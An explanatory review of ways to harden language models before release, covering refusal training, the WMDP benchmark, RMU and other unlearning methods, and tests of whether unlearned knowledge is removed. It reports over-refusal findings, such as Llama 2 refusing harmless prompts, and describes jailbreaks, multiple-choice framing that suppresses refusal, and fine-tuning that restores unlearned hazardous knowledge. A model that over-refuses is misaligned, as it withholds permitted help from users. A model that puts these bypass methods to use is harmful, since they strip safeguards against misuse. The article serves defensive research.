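# Train-time robustness methods for language models: unlearning, circuit breakers and continuous adversarial training compared

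## What it means to harden a language model before release

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, several billion numbers that a developer sets by training the program on a large amount of text. Hardening a model means changing those weights before release so that the model is less useful to people who want to misuse it, for example to get help with a pathogen or malware. Three methods of hardening took their present form in 2024. Unlearning removes a body of dangerous knowledge. Circuit breakers redirect the internal states that lead to harmful output. Continuous adversarial training teaches a model to keep refusing harmful requests while an algorithm distorts its inputs in the most damaging way it can find. All three methods involve parts of the model that users never see, and the differences between them are hard to follow without a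 rough picture of those parts.

### One sentence on its way through a model

Suppose a programmer whose program has frozen asks Llama 3 8B an ordinary question, "How do I kill a Python process?" Llama 3 8B is a small open model from Meta used in many hardening experiments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives the model's dimensions.

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 entries. English text averages just under four characters per token, so these 31 characters make about eight tokens. Each token has an embedding, a row of 4,096 numbers in a large table. Typed text can only select rows from this table, but the numbers could take any value, and almost every combination of 4,096 numbers corresponds to no token. Someone who can set the embeddings directly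 therefore has far more inputs to choose from than someone who can only type.

The eight embeddings then pass through 32 layers. Each layer recomputes the list of numbers for every token, mixing in information from the tokens before that one. The list at "process" can reflect that the question is about a computer, but the list at "kill" cannot, because nothing before it points to one. A layer's output lists are called its activations, or internal representations. For this question, they add up to about a million numbers (8 × 32 × 4,096) before the first word of a reply appears. The model uses the final list at the last token to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next one.

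Training sets the weights by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. For a prompt $x$ and a desired reply $y$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position $t$, given everything before it. A correct token at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program works out which way to move each weight to bring the loss down, moves them all a little, and repeats. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, resumed on a finished model with a smaller and more deliberate set of examples. All three hardening methods are fine-tuning in this sense. They differ in what the loss rewards and in what happens to the model's inputs or activations along the way.

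Training every weight in a large language model takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing a weight matrix $W$ and adding a low-rank adapter, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that training changes only $A$ and $B$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000 with little or no loss of quality. Both defenders and attackers can use these adapters. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used them to install their defence. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open models against tampering (altering weights or activations to remove safeguards), lists them among the techniques that have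 made tampering easier.

### What refusal training leaves in place

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests before using any of the three methods. They collect harmful requests, pair them with refusals, and train the model on these pairs until it declines such requests by default. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 adds borderline prompts, which are harmless questions worded much like harmful ones, and pairs them with helpful answers to keep the model from refusing too much. The question about the Python process would be a suitable example of a borderline prompt.

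This training largely changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained versions. On harmful answers, the predictions of the two versions diverged sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the test requests. When the researchers began its replies for it with a stock apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%, so a few words reproduced most of the effect of safety training in a model that had none.

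A refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the answer, because a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, can still expose the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for unlearning in *The WMDP Benchmark* on the grounds that a jailbreak can't expose knowledge the model doesn't have. To measure such knowledge, they wrote WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of several thousand four-option questions on biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which blind guessing scores 25%. The questions cover material that leads up to or is closely related to the truly dangerous information, so publishing them does little harm. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may still be unable to combine what it knows.

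A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, as recent work with WMDP shows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question both in open form and with four answer options. Llama refused many of the open questions and Qwen far fewer, but both rarely, if ever, refused the multiple-choice versions. Both models answered the multiple-choice versions correctly about as often for questions they had refused in open form as for the rest. The researchers also measured how closely Llama's activations aligned with a direction that tracks refusal. For questions it mostly refused, the alignment was about 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and under 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Qwen showed the same pattern much more weakly. WMDP accuracy therefore measures what a model knows, but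 gives almost no indication of whether it would refuse.

Another weakness of refusal training is that it depends on how a request is worded. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the company's o3 model a technical question about igniting fireworks in two wordings. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the blunt one, though both asked for the same facts. For GPT-5, the company moved to a reward that multiplies two grades of the reply, helpfulness and safety, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is. This improves on judging the request alone, but the reward still grades only what the model writes and does not push the knowledge out of the weights.

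### Threat models and the ladder of access

A threat model states what an attacker wants, what access they have and which moves they may make. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against experienced human testers who wanted harmful answers to requests from a standard list. The testers used an ordinary chat window and could not see the model's internals. They could converse over many turns, for up to 30 minutes per attempt, but could not edit the model's side of the conversation. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against some defences that automated, single-message attacks had beaten less than 10% of the time. The paper warns that the two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results still show that the same defence can look excellent under one threat model and poor under another.

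Access is the part that varies most. It forms a ladder on which each step includes the ones above it in the table.

| Access | What it adds | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Typing messages and reading replies | Any user of a chatbot |
| Programming interface | Sometimes token probabilities, editing the model's earlier replies, or fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Software developers |
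| Control of embeddings or activations | Feeding in numbers that match no text, or altering them between layers | People running the model themselves; testers with special access |
| Possession of the weights | Retraining or editing the model and keeping the result | Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) follow common usage in computer security, calling query-only access black-box, full access to the system white-box, and the many levels in between grey-box. In practice, an attacker who can control the embeddings usually has the weights too, because reaching the embeddings requires running the weights on one's own machine. Researchers treat the two kinds of access separately because they call for different defences. Changing the embeddings leaves the hardened weights intact,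 whereas retraining the model can undo the hardening.

Zou and colleagues test against an attacker who controls the model's embeddings as a stand-in for the worst case, though they call this threat model unrealistically strong for a closed chatbot. Some evidence suggests the stand-in is fair. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran five text attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models that had undergone unlearning. Where tampering through embeddings, activations or fine-tuning recovered more knowledge, the text attacks tended to recover more too. Fine-tuning generally recovered more than the best text attack, so it gives a cautious estimate of what an unforeseen prompt might recover.

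*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates defences that alter the model, as hardening does, from those that surround it, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a filter of this kind, a separate model that flags harmful prompts and replies. On English text it cut the harmful replies of the largest Llama 3 model by 86% but roughly doubled its refusals of harmless requests. A provider can replace a filter overnight without retraining the main model, but the filter protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can leave the filter out. Any protection that stays with an open model must therefore be in the weights, and the person who downloads them can try to remove that too.

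### Three numbers that belong together

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are $N$ attack prompts aimed at a harmful behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's reply, and the judge $c$ (usually another model) returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. Lower is better for the defender. HarmBench supplies 510 such behaviours, from cybercrime to harassment, along with a fixed procedure for attacking models and grading the replies.

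The fixed procedure matters because, before HarmBench, papers let models write replies of different lengths, and that choice alone could shift the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the problem persists and that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that cannot be meaningfully compared. A comparison of rates from different papers is suspect unless the papers used the same attacks, requests and judge.

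Even an accurately measured attack success rate is misleading on its own. As a hypothetical example, four models each receive 100 harmful requests under attack, 100 harmless requests, and an exam with four options per question. On the exam, a model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability, so it cannot refuse.

| Invented model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | Exam score |
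|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 2% | 65% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Writes gibberish | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Carefully hardened | 8% | 4% | 64% |

The two useless models score best if attack success is the only measure. The model that writes gibberish fails the exam, but the one that refuses everything can pass because its knowledge is intact. Counting refusals identifies the model that refuses everything but not the one that writes gibberish. Readers need all three columns to see that the last model is the one worth releasing.

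The usual test for loss of general ability is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions across academic and professional subjects. Researchers often report it beside WMDP, hoping that WMDP scores fall while MMLU scores hold steady. But MMLU can miss a good deal of damage. In tests by Che and colleagues, an older unlearning technique called gradient difference lowered Llama 3 8B's score on the biology part of WMDP from 70% to 25%, which is chance level. Its MMLU score fell moderately, from 64% to 52%, but the model could barely write afterwards, and its score on MT-Bench, which grades long written answers, dropped from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3.

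Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty.

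Models that refuse more are not necessarily safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found practically no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 open models ($r = -0.032$). Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones.

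## Unlearning: training a model to lose a body of knowledge

Unlearning began as a response to a privacy problem. If someone asks a company to delete her data after a model has trained on it, deleting the records doesn't remove what the model memorised. Retraining from scratch without the records would, but that costs far too much for a large model, so researchers looked for cheaper procedures that produce nearly the same model. Safety researchers later adopted the term and many of the techniques for a different purpose, removing a body of knowledge from a model.

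### Two goals under one name

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define both goals by comparison with a retrained model. Let $A(D)$ be the weights that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, and let the forget set $S$ be the example texts whose content the model should lose. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the comparison is between probabilities. A procedure that outputs weights $U$ meets the privacy goal if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

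$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the inequality also holds with $U$ and $A(D \setminus S)$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that had never trained on $S$.

For safety, the goal is $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$ instead of $A(D \setminus S)$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every text in the training data that conveys the knowledge to be removed. The procedure is still given only the sample $S$ and has to generalise from it to the rest of $S^{\text{full}}$.

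If the training data contains 1,000 papers on one virus and the forget set contains ten of them, a model retrained without those ten would still learn the subject well from the other 990. Leaving the original model unchanged may therefore be close to ideal for privacy, but it would achieve nothing for safety.

Researchers disagree about which goal should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues use the term for the safety goal and call the privacy goal "untraining". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for the privacy goal, and they class work on WMDP as capability suppression. The safety goal usually has no retrained model to check against, because nobody knows exactly which web pages a model learned its virology from. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats a retrained reference for WMDP as infeasible. Researchers therefore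 count wrong answers to test questions, though a model can answer wrongly for many reasons other than having lost the knowledge.

Even a retrained reference would leave some concerns. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis may work it out again from the ordinary chemistry it kept. For this reason, they consider privacy a more viable use of unlearning than safety. From here on, "unlearning" refers to the safety goal of removing a capability that a set of example texts describes.

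### How the WMDP questions came about

The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The revised version has 3,668, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants began with a threat model for each field. For cybersecurity, they wrote questions that an attacker might face at each stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to what the intruder does after breaking in. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. In biology and chemistry, two more experts looked for sensitive content, and lawyers assessed the set against US export controls.

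Unlearning relies only on low WMDP scores, which are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. But that evidence holds only if a model that fails on the published questions would also fail on related, more dangerous material. Li and colleagues could check this because they had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is the right test, though it covers only one model and one subject.

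WMDP has stayed in use. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), a paper from November, still treats it as the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge.

### RMU step by step

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless direction and holds its activations on other text in place.

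The method needs two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set is research papers that the writers of the WMDP questions had drawn on. For cybersecurity, it is passages from the code-sharing site GitHub that another language model had rated as detailed offensive material. The WMDP questions never appear in training, so any fall in the score must come from generalisation. The retain set, on which the model should stay the same, is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

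The developer then picks one fairly early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B), keeps a frozen copy of the original model, and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. For a forget text with $L_f$ tokens, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2,$$

where $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of the model in training at token $t$ and $c$ is a constant that sets the length of the target. The loss is averaged over the forget texts.

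For example, if a two-dimensional activation is $(1, 2)$, the direction $\mathbf{u}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, then the target is $c\mathbf{u} = (6, 8)$ and the loss is $(1-6)^2 + (2-8)^2 = 61$. If training moves the activation halfway to the target, to $(3.5, 5)$, the loss falls to 15.25. When the activation reaches the target, its length has grown from about 2.2 to 10 and its direction is unrelated to the text.

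The retain loss uses the same squared distance, but its target is the activation of the frozen copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is large (1,200 for Zephyr-7B), so a drift of only 0.1 in an activation on Wikipedia text adds $1{,}200 \times 0.01 = 12$ to the total. Training therefore keeps such drift small. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and takes at most a few hundred batches of text. Afterwards, a passage about pathogens produces an oversized and uninformative activation at the seventh layer, and the later layers, which were trained on the old kind, can't use it.

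The first version of the paper, released in 2024, described a forerunner called CUT. It used a "novice minus expert" control vector as its target, the difference between a novice-like and an expert-like activation, on the idea that the model should process dangerous text the way a beginner would. Further experiments showed that the novice-expert contrast did not contribute to the forgetting, which came from making the activations longer. A random vector of the same length performed equally well, so Li and colleagues dropped the novice-expert vector and renamed the method.

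RMU is designed to stop someone from extracting the listed knowledge from a hosted model through prompts. In a test of this threat on two prompts, an automated prompt attack called GCG got answers from the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. The threat model excludes people who can retrain the model, and Li and colleagues themselves recovered lost cybersecurity knowledge by fine-tuning.

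### The original results

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU, with chance at 25.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry (not unlearned) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 55.2 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

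RMU lowered biology scores most of the way to chance, while MMLU scores fell by one or two points. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, lowered the score only to 43.8% and left the model barely able to write, with 1.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 7.10 for RMU.

Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. The chemistry column can still serve as an unplanned control. If RMU had simply made the models bad at multiple-choice exams, their chemistry scores would have fallen too, but those scores hardly changed.

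Unlearning damaged some MMLU subjects much more than the average suggests. Yi-34B dropped from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security, while college biology fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. The virology and security questions are introductory ones that a nursing student or a network administrator might ask. Part of the problem is that the retain set is general Wikipedia text, which does little to teach the model which virology is permitted. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on ordinary biology and computing, but RMU performed better without them, because text so close to the forget set can reteach the model what it is supposed to lose. As a remedy, they propose structured access, in which the public gets the unlearned model and vetted researchers get the original.

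### Losses that work on the output

RMU never looks at the words a model would produce. Most other unlearning methods work directly on the probabilities of those words. Gradient difference, for example, takes the ordinary training loss $L$ and reverses its sign on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -L(\text{forget text}) + \lambda\,L(\text{retain text}),$$

where $\lambda$ weights the retain text. The weakness lies in the minus sign. Cutting the probability of a forget text to a tenth improves the score by 2.3, cutting it to a hundredth improves it by 4.6, and so on without limit. Training can go on being rewarded for damage long after the model has stopped reciting anything dangerous, which fits the near-total loss of writing ability that Che and colleagues measured with this method.

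Negative preference optimisation (NPO) takes away most of that endless reward. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives a forget text divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when $r = 1$. It falls to 0.19 at $r = 0.1$ and to 0.02 at $r = 0.01$, so there is almost nothing left to gain and the pressure on the weights fades.

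Maximum-entropy methods train the model to spread its probability evenly over all next tokens when given forget text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each would get a probability of 1/128,000, so this goal also has an end point. Yoon and colleagues group these methods with RMU because both are meant to make the model uninformative on a subject rather than to make particular answers unlikely.

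Unlearning methods that target particular answers may not remove the knowledge behind them. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that after gradient ascent (the forget half of gradient difference) or NPO, models stop producing the target sentence but still produce paraphrases of it. The probability taken from one wording moves to others that convey the same fact. That would be tolerable if the goal were to stop a model reciting a copyrighted page, but it is a serious failure if the goal is to remove knowledge of a pathogen.

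How far apart are the two families, then? Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that they are close relatives. They add a random shift $\mathbf{v}$, with variance $\mu$ in each dimension, to the activation $\mathbf{z}$ of a forget text, and find that the expected loss $\ell$ on that text becomes approximately

$$\ell(\mathbf{z}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\nabla^2 \ell(\mathbf{z})\right).$$

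The added term measures how sharply the loss curves around $\mathbf{z}$. The derivation assumes that this term is positive, so that scrambling the activations raises the loss, as the output methods do deliberately. It also requires the shift to be small, but RMU's shift is large by design, so the derivation is better read as an intuition than as a proof.

The methods' benchmark results are also closer than their different mechanisms would suggest. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* combines forgetting on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with MMLU accuracy in one score for Zephyr-7B. RMU's published figure is 0.677, against 0.640 for gradient difference and about 0.633 for SimNPO, a simplified NPO that needs no reference model. Adding a training term that acts on representations raised SimNPO's score to 0.674. On this evidence, RMU's lead on these benchmarks is modest, but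 the methods differ more on harmless questions that mention a forbidden subject.

### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten term

Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions unrelated to viruses and replaced one wrong answer in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. This change lowered the unlearned models' accuracy. Relative to the original model, the reduction rate was 19.0 for RMU and averaged 43.3 across six output-based methods, with the worst at 58.4.

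Their explanation compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone poisons the training data so that a secret trigger word makes a model misbehave. Unlearning creates similar triggers by accident. The forget loss rewards the model for producing a junk activation whenever it processes certain tokens, but nothing in the loss trains it to check whether the surrounding question is dangerous. Since each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, one such token can corrupt the model's representation of everything that follows. A larger constant $c$ made the problem worse, as this explanation predicts.

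Their fix adds a little random noise to the retain targets during training, so that the model learns to tolerate disturbance on harmless text. It recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU and about half on average for the output methods, and barely changed the normal WMDP and MMLU scores.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) finds the same weakness in models trained to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The models were asked ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". Those trained with gradient difference consistently gave badly degraded answers, often repetitive or incoherent. With JensUn, a method that trains the model to reply "No idea", six of the ten answers contained strings of "No". With the revised version, JensUn++, all ten answers were fluent, so forgetting doesn't have to cause this side effect.

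Some of the damage may come from the forget texts. A research paper on a virus is mostly harmless prose, so a method that scrambles every token also scrambles the harmless ones. *RepSelect* (2026) replaces such papers with short sentences that state only the hazardous fact, three for each of 189 biology questions. Leaving out the unnecessary text greatly reduced the disruption.

### Changing the target

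Several variants keep RMU's two losses but change the forget loss's target. Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length $c$ with a multiple of the original activation's length, which automatically provides the larger push that deeper layers tend to need. In the test with "SARS-CoV-2", however, its reduction rate was 30.2, worse than plain RMU's.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the virology problem by choosing which dimensions of the activation to disturb. The method, SRMU, weights each dimension by comparing its average activation on forget and retain texts, and makes the target large only where the weight is large. In its best-performing form, a dimension that averages 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text would get full weight, and one that averages 1 on both would get a weight of 0.43.

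With Wikipedia text as the retain set, SRMU does only slightly better than RMU. It lowered Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score from 54.7% to 27.2%, while RMU lowered it to 28.4%, with MMLU nearly equal. Separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology remains much harder than separating it from Wikipedia text. When the retain set came from the same field as the forget set, with more than a fifth of the words overlapping, RMU lowered the WMDP score only to 44.8% and SRMU to 37.7%, and both reduced MMLU from 58.5% to about 52%. SRMU was clearly better on this test, but its WMDP score was still far above chance.

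*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction in which activations are pushed matters little for forgetting, as CUT had suggested, but does affect the model's other behaviour. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues pushed activations on forget text along directions that represent concepts, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% it reached with a random direction. But its score on a test of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, while the random direction left it at 38.4%. With the positive-sentiment direction, the model labelled 44.9% of negative sentences as positive, up from 13.3%.

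Choosing the direction could be useful, and a related method, ReVa, targets a refusal direction to make the unlearned model more honest. But Dang and colleagues acknowledge that whoever does the unlearning could also use this choice to tilt the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. WMDP and MMLU may not detect such a change, since scores in the sentiment experiment looked much the same as with a random direction.

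## Whether unlearned knowledge is removed or only suppressed

A model that scores 25% on WMDP after unlearning may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or may still hold it in weights that no longer influence its answers, and the score would be the same in either case. The difference matters once outsiders can train the model, because a little fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge, while the model would have to relearn removed knowledge from scratch.

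### What would count as removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and suppose that developers in both worlds train a model and then make it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which world a model comes from. In symbols,

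$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure and $I$ the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Knowledge is suppressed when the model stops giving the answer but its weights still reveal it. The definition covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess, since a model could work out other facts from what it kept.

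Nobody can calculate this quantity for billions of weights, so researchers test whether the knowledge remains by fine-tuning the unlearned model on examples of the unlearned material and tracking how fast the ability returns. If the knowledge is gone, the model should take as long to relearn it as a model that never had it takes to learn it. The comparison is needed because a model that recovers in 100 steps may have kept the knowledge, or the knowledge may be easy to learn.

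The natural comparison for an unlearned model is an oracle, a model trained from scratch on the same data without the unwanted material. Full-sized language models rarely have one, so Deeb and Roger designed a test that doesn't need it. They split the facts into two groups that give no clues about each other, unlearn both, retrain the model on one and test it on the other. For example, learning the years of some historical events doesn't teach a model the years of others. If the retrained model gets the held-back years right, it must have retained them through unlearning.

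In one experiment, Llama 3 8B models that had undergone unlearning were retrained on 628 facts and tested on another 157. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions or WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. After retraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy before unlearning, whichever method had been used. That figure includes lucky guesses. For a model that originally scored 64%, guessing alone would count as 39% recovery, and 88% recovery would mean a score of 56%. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, likewise raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to near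 its original 64.4%.

Relearning tests can mislead in both directions. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning on retain data alone may teach a model something about a forget set it has never seen, so successful unlearning can look like failure. The speed of relearning also depends on whether the new examples have the same format as those used in unlearning. A model may also recover little because it is too badly damaged to do much at all. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU regained 27 points of WMDP accuracy and Adaptive RMU 30, while some other versions regained little only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

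### Imitating a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used models small enough that they could also train an oracle, meaning a model never trained on the skill to be unlearned. In their language experiment, that skill was Korean. They trained a reference model with 100 million weights on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same design on the English alone. In their arithmetic experiment, the skills to be unlearned were multiplication and division. They trained the reference model on English text and all four operations, and the oracle on extra English in place of the multiplication and division.

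They then gave the reference model the best target an unlearning method could have. They fine-tuned it to reproduce the oracle's probabilities for the next token, on the forget set as well as the retain set. The loss was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the oracle's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the imitator's. It is zero only when the two agree on every token. If the oracle splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the imitator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

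The loss fell close to zero, so on these texts the reference model behaved almost exactly like the oracle, which had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the forget set for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the worst result for the defender. The reference model regained Korean far faster than the oracle learned it, and the same happened with multiplication and division.

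To check whether imitation itself makes a model learn quickly, they trained another model to imitate the same oracle with the same loss, but starting from random weights. It learned the forgotten material about as slowly as the oracle did. The two imitators produced nearly identical outputs and differed only in their starting weights, so the fast relearning must come from something that survived in the weights of the model originally trained on Korean.

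Correct outputs don't prove removal because many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs on a given set of texts. Fine-tuning changes the weights only until the outputs match, probably by blocking the path from the Korean-processing weights to the output. Once the path is blocked, the loss is near zero and nothing pushes training to dismantle those weights, so later fine-tuning only has to unblock the path. A similar objection applies to RMU. Its loss acts on activations, but it changes only three layers and leaves whatever the other layers store in place. The formal definition of unlearning for privacy avoids the problem by comparing weights instead of outputs, but it is much harder to satisfy.

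### Distilling into fresh weights

The slow-learning imitator suggests distillation as a remedy, which means training one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities. Companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. To avoid depending on an oracle, Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU, then distilled the result into a student with random starting weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, which no longer include Korean.

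All the distilled students relearned more slowly than their teachers, some nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, while the maximum entropy teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning than the maximum entropy student.

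Starting from random weights means paying for most of the original training again. A cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation. The damage step is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind that initialises a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student is a fresh network. Distillation then runs until the student regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

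More damage makes a model more resistant to relearning but takes more computation to repair. For Korean, $\alpha = 0.2$ already slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed 0.55 or more. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the text for distillation can be unlabelled, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. The saving in computation is modest by comparison, and UNDO still needs far more than the few hundred batches that RMU takes. UNDO makes most sense for a developer who already plans to distil the model.

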